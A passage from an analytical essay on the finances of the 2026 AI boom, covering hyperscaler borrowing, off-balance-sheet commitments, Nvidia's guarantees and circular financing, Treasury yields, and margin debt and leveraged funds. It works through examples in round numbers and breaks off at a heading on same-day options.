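He was also right that their borrowing has grown fast. Patterson and Mallaby said in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, that hyperscalers sold ten times as many bonds by value in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. The increase started from a small base, because until about a year earlier these companies had mostly paid for their growth with their own cash. Mallaby put AI companies' bond sales at a few hundred billion dollars. All US companies with investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to companies they think are fairly unlikely to default, will sell about $2 trillion of bonds in 2026. Technology companies accounted for about a third of the total in July.

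Meta may soon borrow much more. In May its managers showed the board three scenarios and told advisers that these implied raising hundreds of billions of dollars within several years, perhaps starting in autumn 2026. EconoTimes found this in a document Meta filed on 21 October, which describes a possible need rather than a deal. Some of the money could come from shareholders, since the board has approved a new class of non-voting shares from January 2027. The filing seems to support Cuban's choice of Meta better than one quarter's cash flow does.

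### Hyperion and debt off the balance sheet

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes. Some obligations don't appear there as debt, either because another company borrowed the money or because payment isn't due until the supplier delivers.

Meta's Hyperion data-centre campus in Louisiana is an example of the first kind. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture is spending about $27 billion on the buildings, power and cooling. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by selling bonds that run until 2049. Meta rents the whole campus, and its rent repays the bondholders.

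Meta's first leases last only four years, with options to extend, while the bonds last more than 20. Meta therefore also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years. If it leaves in that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $8 billion, or the cap if that was lower. Investors would bear any loss beyond the cap.

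The arrangement makes Meta's free cash flow look healthier than if Meta had built the campus alone, because Meta will pay for the campus through rent instead. Blue Owl's 80% of $27 billion is $21.6 billion. Spread evenly over four years of building, that is about $1.4 billion a quarter, which would have increased Meta's third-quarter shortfall from $2.1 billion to about $3.5 billion.

Orders and leases that haven't started are much larger. Patterson and Mallaby cite a Wall Street Journal estimate from August that nine large technology companies had about $3 trillion of AI-related commitments off their balance sheets. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, which is more than six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at its 2026 pace.

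These totals shouldn't simply be added to debt. A company that has ordered chips will get them in return for its payments, while a borrower has to repay money it has already received. Some commitments also cover everyday running costs already counted in operating cash flow. But the commitments do make it harder to stop spending, which weakens the best argument for lending to these companies, that they could stop building and use the cash to repay their debts.

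### Whether the companies can repay

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft came into the boom with very little debt. Even after this year's bond sales, their debt relative to earnings is well below the S&P 500 average, Mallaby said. Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, which is less than eight months of operating cash flow. Its credit rating is AA−, well within investment grade. In the third quarter, its income from savings and other sources slightly exceeded its interest costs.

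Meta could borrow much more and still pay its lenders, though shareholders would notice the added interest. If it borrowed another $200 billion at 7%, the interest would be $14 billion a year. That is roughly a tenth of the cash its operations generate, which is about $131 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. It is also more than 25% of annualized operating profit, based on the $13.0 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter.

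In Minsky's terms, these four companies can pay both interest and principal from their income if they are free to cut their building programmes. In one quarter, Alphabet's operating cash flow was larger than the total it raised by selling notes.

The prices of their bonds also suggest there isn't a debt bubble, in which lenders would charge too little for the risk. Meta paid only about 0.4 percentage points more than the US government on a bond with about four years to run. On a bond due in 2066, it had to offer more than 7%, which was between 1.4 and 1.8 points above 30-year government bonds. Lenders seem much more cautious about lending to Meta for 40 years than for four.

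Oracle is weaker. S&P, a rating agency, cut its rating in July from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Mallaby said Oracle was becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the index of investment-grade corporate bonds. If agencies cut the rating again, funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell their Oracle bonds, and Oracle would pay more to borrow while its building programme was still under way.

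Oracle also depends heavily on one customer. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from it over roughly five years from 2027, or about $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's entire annualised revenue in November, which was about $50 billion. Oracle has to raise the money for the data centres before OpenAI's payments arrive. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its bondholders, and lenders could become wary of other AI companies with better finances.

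### Private credit and loans against chips

Much of the rest of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other lenders that aren't banks. The lender usually keeps the loan instead of selling it on a public market, so outsiders can't see a market price fall when the borrower is in trouble. Patterson said private credit might have to supply about $1 trillion for AI.

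CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, had $35.6 billion in loan repayments to make as of the end of June, including $4.4 billion due by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its net interest costs were $1.18 billion in the first half of the year, more than double those in the first half of 2025. The company said its cash and capacity to borrow would cover its obligations for the next year. Because it is relying partly on new loans to repay old ones, CoreWeave is in a more fragile position than Meta or Alphabet.

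CoreWeave's financing this year included an $8.5 billion credit agreement with a group of banks. Critics object that CoreWeave borrows for five years to buy chips that may lose their value sooner. Mallaby replied that three-year-old AI chips generally sell for about half their original price. If CoreWeave bought $100 of chips with a five-year loan for the full amount and repaid equal amounts of principal each year, after three years it would owe $40 and the chips would be worth $50. The lender could still recover its money by selling them. If a much better chip had cut the resale price to $30, the lender would be $10 short. The price could fall further if many lenders tried to sell at once, so today's resale prices are an uncertain guide.

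CoreWeave also signs a customer before it buys the chips, so the customer still owes rent if demand for AI falls. This works well when the customer is Amazon or Google, but a contract with OpenAI protects CoreWeave's lenders only to the extent that OpenAI can pay, and Oracle's lenders depend on OpenAI too.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Patterson and Mallaby that he was much less worried about a repeat of 2008, mainly because leverage is lower now. Before the 2008 crisis, investment banks such as Lehman Brothers had leverage of more than 30 times. At 30 times, a fall of a little over 3% in the value of what a bank owns wipes out its owners' stake. Slok put the figure for banks today at about 10. For business development companies, a type of US fund that lends to private companies and finances many data centres, he put it between one and two, and the law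 caps it at two. A fund that has borrowed $2 for every $1 of its own could lose a third of its assets before its lenders lost anything.

His other reason was that today's lenders have more time to pay what they owe. The banks of 2008 depended on money that depositors and other lenders could withdraw overnight. An insurer that has sold annuities doesn't have to pay out for 20 or 30 years, so it can hold a data-centre loan through a bad year.

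Both points make a sudden chain of failures less likely, though losses would still reach the savers and pensioners whose money these institutions invest. Patterson objected that lenders outside the banking system disclose less and that nobody knows for sure how much leverage there is. The legal cap covers one type of fund, and a fund within the cap may be lending to a company that has borrowed heavily. Slok also isn't neutral. Apollo invests in private credit and, according to Tiarsmith, is one of the firms helping Nvidia raise more than $500 billion for AI laboratories' data centres.

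### Competing with the US government for lenders

Cuban's phrase "debt bubble in the United States of America" covers both AI companies' debts and the government's. The hyperscalers and the government sell bonds to many of the same fund managers, and Mallaby had seen figures suggesting that bond funds had already moved money from government bonds into bonds like Meta's. In August, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried enough to suggest that AI companies sell more medium-term bonds and fewer long-term ones.

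Cuban's figures for the ten-year yield and the yearly interest bill were about right. The 30-year government yield had already reached 5.31% in the summer, its highest since 2007. The government pays about $1 trillion a year in interest on almost $32 trillion of tradable debt, an average rate of roughly 3%. That is about two percentage points less than investors now want for a new ten-year bond, so the interest bill will keep rising as the government replaces maturing bonds at higher rates, even if yields stop going up.

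The sum for a further rise is simple:

$10 trillion of refinanced debt × 1% = $100 billion more interest a year

That is close to the $95 billion a year that a one-point increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate would cost the Treasury, according to a Fortune headline on Gerut's page. An extra $100 billion would take nearly 2% of federal revenue. If the yield on the same $10 trillion rose from 5.2% to the 8% that Cuban imagined, the extra cost would be $280 billion a year.

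New borrowing also adds to the government's interest costs. The deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, and borrowing $2 trillion at 5.2% costs $104 billion a year in interest. A rise of one percentage point in the rate on $10 trillion of existing debt would add about the same amount.

Bessent tried to bring yields down by having the Treasury buy back long-term bonds with money from selling short-term ones. Ten-year and 30-year yields fell a little, although news about the Iran war that lowered oil prices may have helped. The purchases don't reduce the total debt, and they make the government more exposed to the next rise in short-term rates. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, Bessent's former mentor, argued in a newspaper article that the government should deal with its long-term finances instead. By October the ten-year yield was above 5%.

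### How much AI borrowing adds to yields

Patterson and Mallaby both thought AI debt was pushing government yields up only "at the margin", as Patterson put it. They attributed most of the rise to the deficit, inflation above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, uncertainty about government policy, and an economy strong enough that investors expected higher interest rates.

A rough calculation supports them. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that an increase in federal debt equal to 1% of GDP raises interest rates by 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points. If company debt has a similar effect, $300 billion of AI bonds, about 1% of US GDP, would raise yields from 5.17% to 5.20% at most. Even if the whole $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments turned into debt, yields would rise by about 0.2 or 0.3 points, so a jump to 8% would need another cause.

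The estimate describes a gradual effect across the whole market, and a few very large sales of 30-year and 40-year bonds could temporarily move long-term yields more. Building data centres also affects yields because it creates demand for workers, power and equipment, which adds to growth and inflation and gives the Federal Reserve a reason to raise rates. This would happen even if the hyperscalers paid for everything in cash, and the effect could easily be larger than that of their borrowing.

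The $2 trillion of investment-grade company bonds includes bonds that replace old ones, while the deficit of almost $2 trillion is only the government's additional borrowing, so the similar totals don't show that companies and the government compete as equals. Mallaby thought Bessent had the problem backwards, and that the government's deficit was raising costs for companies and slowing the AI development that the administration wanted.

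Cuban said that "something gets crowded out". That is likely to be home buyers, smaller companies and AI builders with weak finances, because the hyperscalers can afford higher yields and the government will pay whatever it must. Jensen Huang told CNBC four days before Cuban's interview came out that AI companies wanted much more capital than was available, so some builders may already be having trouble.

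### What could turn the debt into a crisis

Almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. The survey is stronger evidence that fund managers are worried than that the borrowing is dangerous, although worried lenders can cause a crisis by refusing to renew loans.

Slok was more worried about the speed of the building than about the lenders. Spending on fibre-optic cable rose over several years from about 0.5% of GDP to a peak of 1.2%, and its reversal coincided with a modest recession in 2001. He estimated that data-centre building was now about 1% of GDP and expected it to peak at about 3%. If it fell from 3% back to 1% in a single year, the lost spending would equal almost a year of growth at the current rate of 2.1%. The effect on the US economy would be smaller, because many of the chips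 are imported and a fall in imports would offset part of the loss. This could happen without any defaults if builders stopped ordering.

Slok also thought lenders could lose money whether companies adopted AI slowly or quickly. Slow adoption would leave data centres without enough income. Very fast adoption could push unemployment to 10% or 20%, leaving people without the wages to repay their loans. He didn't say how likely either risk was, so his argument doesn't show that a debt crisis is coming.

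Ray Dalio's argument starts with the difference between wealth, which can exist on paper, and money, which is needed to repay a loan. In an example he gave on *The Diary of a CEO*, retold in Lichtenberg's *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (2026), someone buys a stake in an AI company for $100 and borrows against it. Then many investors need cash at once, and their selling drives the price down to $25. If the owner had borrowed $60, selling the stake would leave $35 still to repay.

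Dalio said bubbles usually end because of rising interest rates, which make debts harder to pay, and a surge of new shares, which uses up buyers' money. Both were present by November 2026. Bond yields had risen, Alphabet had sold $12.4 billion of shares in a quarter, and both Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX had gone public. He also sees the boom as part of a cycle of roughly 80 years in which debt, inequality and political conflict build up together. This claim is much harder to test because so few such cycles have happened.

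His example fits people who borrow against AI shares better than it fits the largest hyperscalers. Meta's lenders rely on its cash from advertising, which a fall in its share price wouldn't directly reduce. Oracle and CoreWeave are more exposed because part of their income depends on OpenAI, which loses money and pays some of its bills with investors' money. Those investors could stop funding it if the value of their stake fell from $100 to $25.

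## Checking how far Nvidia finances its own customers

Cuban said that Nvidia was in effect "subsidizing half the industry". He was describing circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees customers who then buy its products. Investors treat chip sales as evidence that demand for AI is real, but that evidence is weaker if the seller helped pay for the chips. Nvidia does this on a very large scale, but "half" is too high. It expects the AI laboratories it supports to account for about a quarter of its business next year.

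### Who bears the loss

When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, the customer gets cash it never has to repay. If the customer goes bankrupt, Nvidia will probably lose everything it paid, because creditors are paid before shareholders. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI laboratories by August 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter essay, that Nvidia's whole portfolio of stakes, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the data-centre developer SB Energy, is worth nearly $100 billion.

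These stakes also affect Nvidia's own profit. In the quarter to July, its official net income was $59.7 billion, compared with $54.0 billion on Nvidia's adjusted measure. Operating profit was almost the same on both measures, so the extra $5.7 billion came from outside its chip business, most likely from stakes that had gained value. Nvidia's reported profit therefore rises and falls with the prices investors pay for AI companies.

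If a loan isn't repaid, the lender bears the loss. "We're not making loans," Kress said. Instead, Nvidia has formed partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors. Those investors would bear the losses, except on anything Nvidia guarantees. In August the partnerships were still subject to final agreements.

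Nvidia comes closest to lending when it lets customers pay later. The average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, according to Tunguz in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*. Nvidia was selling about $1 billion of products a day, so the 15 extra days meant customers owed it roughly $16 billion more. Kress said the longer terms were for large purchases by certain customers with investment-grade ratings, so the risk of default is low.

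A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the customer fails to pay. Nvidia's guarantees total at most $108.5 billion, of which $105 billion is for one site, the PORTS-Pike campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI will rent the campus on 20-year leases. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* reproduces Kress's written account of the terms. The guarantee covers the land, power and buildings, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays up to the cap, and the landlord and its lenders bear any loss beyond that.

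Nvidia doesn't owe anything on the Ohio campus yet. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready, with the first phase expected in the financial year that starts in early 2028. Kress added in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and compute purchases were under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

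Nvidia also supports neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. It promises some of them a minimum income by agreeing to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. In return, it takes a share of what they earn above that minimum. If too few customers rent the capacity, Nvidia pays the minimum, and the neocloud and its lenders bear the rest of the loss.

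These promises bring the total above $108.5 billion. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. The $164.5 billion appears to include the Ohio campus.

### The support against Nvidia's revenue and cash

Nvidia's revenue for the financial year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on $293.6 billion for the first three quarters and the company's fourth-quarter forecast of $130 billion (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Free cash flow was $21.3 billion in the quarter to July (Constellation Research, *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*), or about $85 billion a year at that rate.

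| Support | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Years of free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in leading AI laboratories | Nearly $50 billion | 12% | 0.6 |
| Guarantees, at their maximum | $108.5 billion | 26% | 1.3 |
| Guarantees and other commitments, as counted by The Information | $164.5 billion | 39% | 1.9 |
| Outside capital that the partnerships hope to raise | Over $500 billion | 118% | 5.9 |

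The last row is other people's money, so it shows how much building Nvidia wants but is little help in estimating how much Nvidia could lose.

The cash comparison probably makes Nvidia look weaker than it is. Free cash flow in that quarter was about a third of profit, partly because customers were slower to pay and Nvidia was stocking up for a new line of chips. In the following quarter, Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. At that rate, suspending these payouts for a year would free up $112 billion, enough to cover the full $108.5 billion.

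Kress called the $50 billion of investments "a small fraction" of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period, but she didn't say how long that period was. At the July quarter's rate, Nvidia would generate $50 billion of free cash flow in seven months.

The guarantees could also grow. The Ohio campus will start with 4.25 gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), so the cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate. It has also promised some credit support for nearly two gigawatts to a second AI laboratory, which it didn't name.

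### One guaranteed deal from loan to default

The following deal is an illustration in round numbers. Its proportions come from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said in August that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia.

1. A lender gives a developer $20 billion to buy land, connect power and put up the building.
2. An AI laboratory rents the building for 20 years at $2 billion a year. The lender doubts that such a young company will last that long, so Nvidia guarantees the rent up to a total of $20 billion. The cap falls by $1 billion for each year of rent that the laboratory pays.
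3. The laboratory raises $40 billion from investors and spends it on Nvidia equipment. Nvidia has about $30 billion left after production costs.
4. Three years later the laboratory runs out of money. The developer finds a new tenant who will pay only $1 billion a year, and Nvidia makes up the other $1 billion for the remaining 17 years.

Nvidia makes $30 billion at the start, then gradually pays out $17 billion. The lender gets all its money back. The investors who paid for the equipment lose whatever they haven't earned back and can't recover by selling the equipment second-hand. If no new tenant appeared, Nvidia would have to pay the full $2 billion a year and would reach its cap after eight and a half years. The developer, and then the lender, would bear the remaining losses.

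The actual Ohio figures support the same conclusion. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment on the campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At the gross margin of about 72% that it forecasts for next year, even the lower figure would leave about $108 billion after production costs, slightly more than the $105 billion guarantee. Nvidia could rationally make this deal even if it thought OpenAI might fail, so the guarantee is weak evidence that Nvidia has confidence in OpenAI.

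### The reports of July 2026

Reports of Nvidia's plan to finance OpenAI's $250 billion building programme sent AI shares down sharply on 27 July. Throughout the summer, critics called Nvidia's support for its customers circular financing, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*.

CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15% in October, when its shares and those of two other neoclouds fell by 15% to 20% in a week. A company that lenders distrust this much can save a great deal by borrowing with Nvidia's guarantee, so the critics have a point and Cuban's word "subsidizing" is fair. Nvidia does get something in return. For example, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the Ohio campus, with limited exceptions.

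Nvidia announced the $500 billion partnerships on 10 August and the Ohio guarantee a week later. By late August its shares had gained 12% in 2026, roughly a fifth of the rise in a leading index of chipmakers. Fortune (2026) attributes the weaker gain to Nvidia's support for its customers. Investors who mark a company down for circular financing are taking the risk into account, which they might not do in a full-blown mania.

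### Lucent's loans to telecom companies

Telecom equipment makers did much the same in the late 1990s, mostly with loans. By 2000 Lucent, one of the largest, had committed as much as $8.1 billion to financing its customers, many of them new companies without profits. That was about a quarter of its roughly $34 billion in yearly revenue. Nvidia's guarantees are also about a quarter of its revenue, so the comparison is reasonable.

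Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million, after Lucent refused to lend it more. A federal appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make it buy equipment long before it needed any, which let Lucent report higher sales.

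Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad customer debts in its 2001 financial year, but lost orders did more damage. Revenue fell from about $21 billion that year to $12 billion the next. Lost orders would probably hurt Nvidia more than customer defaults too. If its revenue grows by 75% next year, as it forecasts, a quarter of its revenue will be about $185 billion. At a 72% margin, those sales would bring in $133 billion after production costs. Losing them for one year, with no other buyers for the chips, would cost Nvidia more than paying out every guarantee in full.

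Nvidia can absorb far larger losses than Lucent could. Lucent's commitments equaled nearly seven years of profit at its 2000 level of about $1.2 billion, while Nvidia's guarantees equal about five months of profit at its latest rate. Nvidia also doesn't have to find the cash up front, because payments under a rent guarantee would normally fall due year by year.

Nvidia's position is worse than Lucent's was in one respect. Lucent spread its loans among many customers, while 97% of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, which is still losing money.

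### Telling real demand from financed demand

Kress said in August, "we know some will call this circular financing", but said Nvidia sees it differently. She argued that the laboratories have plenty of customers but lack the long credit history lenders want before financing such large projects. She added that independent lenders judge each deal on its merits, and that Nvidia's equipment could go to someone else if a customer failed.

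This is still circular financing by the usual definition, but her points bear on whether it is dangerous. Her point about lenders is weak, because a lender with a guarantee can approve a deal just because it trusts Nvidia. Her point about moving equipment is stronger while chips are scarce. Kress said every cloud company was using all its Nvidia chips, and Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cites high rental prices as evidence of a shortage. In a general slump, though, few other customers might want the equipment.

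It is odd for a company that can sell every chip it makes to guarantee someone else's rent. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue could double next year, but Nvidia expected to make only enough chips for growth of about 70%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, raised that figure to 75% in November. Nvidia expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028, and the first phase of the Ohio guarantee should begin in the year after that. The guarantee therefore looks like a way to secure a buyer for when chips are no longer scarce.

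The share of sales that goes to supported customers is the most useful figure to watch. Kress's estimate of a quarter covers only AI laboratories and leaves out supported neoclouds. It may also miss chips that a hyperscaler buys to rent to OpenAI. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales and everyone else for $47.5 billion, or 44%. Cuban's "half" would be nearly right if Nvidia supported every customer in the second group, but that group includes carmakers, drug companies and trading firms with their own money.

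Investors finance much more of the demand than Nvidia does. Kress said venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of that money on compute. That comes to about $280 billion, while Nvidia's total revenue over about the same period was $178 billion. Companies will spend some of the $280 billion later, and much of it on renting chips rather than buying them. Even so, a fall in Nvidia's share of the financing wouldn't prove that customers were paying for compute from their own revenue.

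Better evidence would be laboratories paying for compute from revenue, or signing long leases without a guarantee. Kress said the unnamed laboratory had already secured substantial capacity without Nvidia's credit support, which is encouraging. Huang had heard that investors in data centres costing about $50 billion now get their money back in less than a year, but if that were typical, lenders would hardly need Nvidia's guarantee.

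### What a better rival chip would do

In July Cuban warned that one breakthrough by a rival chipmaker could undo the arrangement. If a competitor sold a chip that did the same work at half the cost, neoclouds would have to cut what they charge for the use of Nvidia chips, and some would struggle to pay their own rent. Nvidia would then have to start paying under its guarantees just as its sales were falling. Its stakes in AI laboratories might keep their value better, because cheaper compute would help the laboratories.

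Nvidia has funded some of its possible rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips, and an analyst on the August call mentioned OpenAI's claim that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell line. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models for a single service, while Nvidia's handle every stage of AI work in any cloud. Even so, Morningstar expects the big technology companies to keep looking for alternatives.

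A rival's breakthrough wouldn't empty the data centres right away, because the rival would need memory chips and factory capacity that are already scarce. The Ohio guarantee also covers the site, not the chips, and the site would still be useful with another company's equipment if Nvidia allowed it.

Nvidia's orders to its suppliers are a bigger danger. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, mainly memory, rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, more than three times its guarantees. If customers switched to another chip, Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers, although it could probably resell some of the memory.

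## Checking for speculative trading in AI shares

Speculative trading means buying something mainly in the hope of selling it at a higher price, with little regard for what it will earn. IBTimes UK lists it among Cuban's worries in October. Nobody can see why investors buy, so checking for speculation means looking for trades that make little sense for a long-term owner. Examples are buying shares with borrowed money, trading options that expire within hours and buying funds that multiply a share's daily moves.

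All of these use leverage, which magnifies the gains and losses on an investor's own money. It matters even when shares are fairly priced, because it can force investors to sell after prices fall.

### Money borrowed to buy shares

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from their brokers against the shares in their accounts. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports the total each month in *Margin Statistics* for the brokers it oversees. Wong and Mulvey (2026) reported in *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* that the total reached a record of about $1.5 trillion in June 2026, roughly 50% more than a year earlier.

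Margin debt has since fallen slightly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) puts it at $1.48 trillion in September, and blogger Alex Mark's *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (2026) puts it at $1.448 trillion in October.

The table compares 2026 with three earlier peaks, using figures from two articles on the broker Webull's website and from Advisor Perspectives' *Margin Debt Risk* (2026).

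| Peak in margin debt | Amount | Fast yearly growth near the peak | Share of the S&P 500's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Just under $300 billion | 80% (March 2000) | 2.3% |
| July 2007 | $416 billion | 63% (July 2007) | 3.0% |
| October 2021 | $936 billion | 72% (spring 2021) | – |
| June 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 54% (May 2026) | 2.3% |

The dollar record means little, because margin debt usually rises when share prices do. US rules let investors borrow up to half the price of most shares, so an investor with $100 can borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, they are worth $220 and the investor's own stake is $120. The investor can then borrow another $20 to buy more shares, which increases the debt by 20%, and still owe only half of what all the shares are worth.

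The S&P 500 rose 19.0% in the year to August 2026, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics August 2026* (2026), and margin debt rose about 37%. If every borrower had started at the 50% limit and kept borrowing up to it, debt would have risen 38%. Most people borrow less than the limit, so the two debt figures are close partly by luck, but debt could have grown almost this fast without investors becoming more willing to take risks. They still had to keep taking out new loans as prices rose. This is the loop that Kindleberger described, in which higher prices make lending look safe.

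Dividing margin debt by the value of the shares is an imperfect solution to the problem. Advisor Perspectives objects that rising prices increase both numbers, so the ratio hardly moves even in a mania. One of the Webull articles presents the 2026 ratio of 2.3% as reassuring because it is in line with the historical average, but the ratio was also 2.3% in March 2000, just before the S&P 500 lost almost half its value.

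How high margin debt looks also depends on what it is compared with. Wealth in America, a financial statistics website, compares it with a broader measure of US shares and gets 1.13% for 2025, well below the record of 1.63% in 2000. The site also puts margin debt at 3.89% of GDP in 2025, the highest since the dot-com boom. The two comparisons differ because share prices are at a record relative to the economy.

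FINRA's $1.448 trillion total doesn't show which shares the borrowers own, and some of the debt is secured on shares in banks and oil companies rather than AI shares. The total also doesn't separate individuals from professional investors, and FINRA warns that some monthly changes may come from brokers altering how they calculate their figures.

### Whether margin debt can warn of a fall

Another article on Webull's website counts four periods in three decades when margin debt rose by at least 65% in a fairly short time, and says serious falls in share prices followed the first three. The fourth is the current boom, in which margin debt grew by about 77% between April 2025 and June 2026. But the earlier periods lasted 12, 13 and 19 months, and letting the length vary makes it easier to find a large rise. The current period also starts from a low point, because margin debt had dropped by 9%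 in the three months to April 2025. Over the 12 months to May 2026, margin debt rose by 54%, less than in any of the earlier booms.

The slowdown in borrowing growth since May could itself be a warning. Paul Ciana, a strategist at Bank of America, associates earlier market peaks with borrowing that cooled after extreme growth, EconoTimes reported. Yearly growth fell from 53.7% in May to 31.4% in September, which fits that pattern. But the slowdown could also mean that some people sensibly decided to owe less.

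Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* (2026) combines the level of margin debt, its distance from trend and how long it has stayed high into an index from zero to 100. The index was high around the 1987 crash, the dot-com peak and the 2008 financial crisis, and its reading for June 2026 was in the top tenth. It also went above 80 in early 2014, but the worst that followed was a pause in the market's rise. A reading of 90 means borrowing is unusually stretched, not that there is a 90% chance of a crash.

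Advisor Perspectives also tracks how much more investors owe their brokers than they keep with them in cash. The gap was $1.05 trillion in September 2026. Investors had about 29 cents of cash at their brokers for each dollar they owed, down from 35 cents in August 2025, so they have less to draw on there if brokers demand money, though they may have more at a bank. The gap was widest six months before the S&P 500 peaked in 2000, four months before it peaked in 2007 and two months before it peaked in 2021. In 2025 there was no lag. Advisor Perspectives reasonably concludes that there are too few cases to forecast a fall from the size of the gap.

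### How a fall becomes forced selling

Suppose the same investor holds $200 of shares, bought with $100 of their own money and $100 of debt. A US broker must ensure that the customer's stake stays above 25% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 10%, to $180, the stake is $80, or 44%, and the broker takes no action. If they fall to $125, the stake is $25, or 20%, and the broker makes a margin call, a demand to bring the stake back up to the minimum.

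The investor can meet the margin call with $6.25 in cash. Otherwise, they have to sell $25 of shares to repay part of the loan, leaving $100 of shares and $75 of debt. Each dollar the investor can't add therefore requires $4 of sales. If the investor does nothing, the broker can sell the shares. Those sales push the price down further, which can trigger margin calls for other investors.

Many brokers set a higher minimum for volatile shares. If the minimum is 40%, the margin call would come after a fall of about 17%. Shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell by 15% to 20% in a week in October 2026, so someone who had borrowed the maximum to buy them could have faced a margin call within days.

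Margin debt fell by about $30 billion that month. It also fell by about $50 billion between the end of June and the end of August, a period that includes the sharp drop in AI shares on 27 July. Forced selling may have caused some of these declines, but FINRA's monthly totals don't separate loans repaid because of margin calls from loans repaid by choice.

Forced sales can do damage even when they are small relative to the whole market. If investors with a tenth of October's margin debt had to repay a quarter of their loans, they would sell about $36 billion of shares, less than 0.1% of the S&P 500's value. Few people would notice those sales if they were spread over a month and hundreds of companies, but they could move prices a lot if they were concentrated in a handful of AI shares on one afternoon.

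### Funds that multiply a share's daily moves

A leveraged fund promises a multiple of the daily return of a share or index. To maintain that multiple, it has to trade after every move, even a small one, rather than only when a margin threshold is crossed.

Suppose investors put $100 into a fund that promises twice a share's daily move. The fund holds $200 of exposure to the share, usually through contracts with banks. If the share falls by 10%, the fund loses $20 and has $80 left. Its exposure is now $180, but it needs $160 for the next day, twice its remaining $80, so it must sell $20 of exposure into a falling market. After a 10% rise it would have to buy $20, so these funds add to price movements in both directions.

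The general rule is:

exposure to sell = multiple × (multiple − 1) × fund's assets × percentage fall

A fund that promises three times the daily move has to sell $60 for every $100 of assets after the same 10% fall. Funds that bet against a share also have to sell when it falls, so both kinds sell on the same afternoon. For every $100 of assets, a fund that promises minus two times the daily move gains $20 when the share falls by 10%, and then has to increase its bet by selling another $60.

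At these rates, double funds sell $2 billion for every $10 billion in assets after a 10% fall. New money can offset this. If investors put $10 into the first fund after the fall, its assets rise to $90 and it doesn't need to sell anything. Such buying can hold prices up for a while, but once it stops, the funds have to sell the full amount after any further fall.

The size of these funds is better evidence of speculation than margin debt is, because the funds suit long-term owners badly. If a share falls by 10% and then regains its old price, the double fund goes from $100 to $80 and then to about $98. Repeated swings add to the loss, so few people would choose such a fund to share in a company's profits over the next decade. The total can still mislead, because a double fund's assets grow about twice as fast as the share price without any new investors, and a total that includes funds betting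 on a fall overstates optimism about the shares.

### Options that expire the same day

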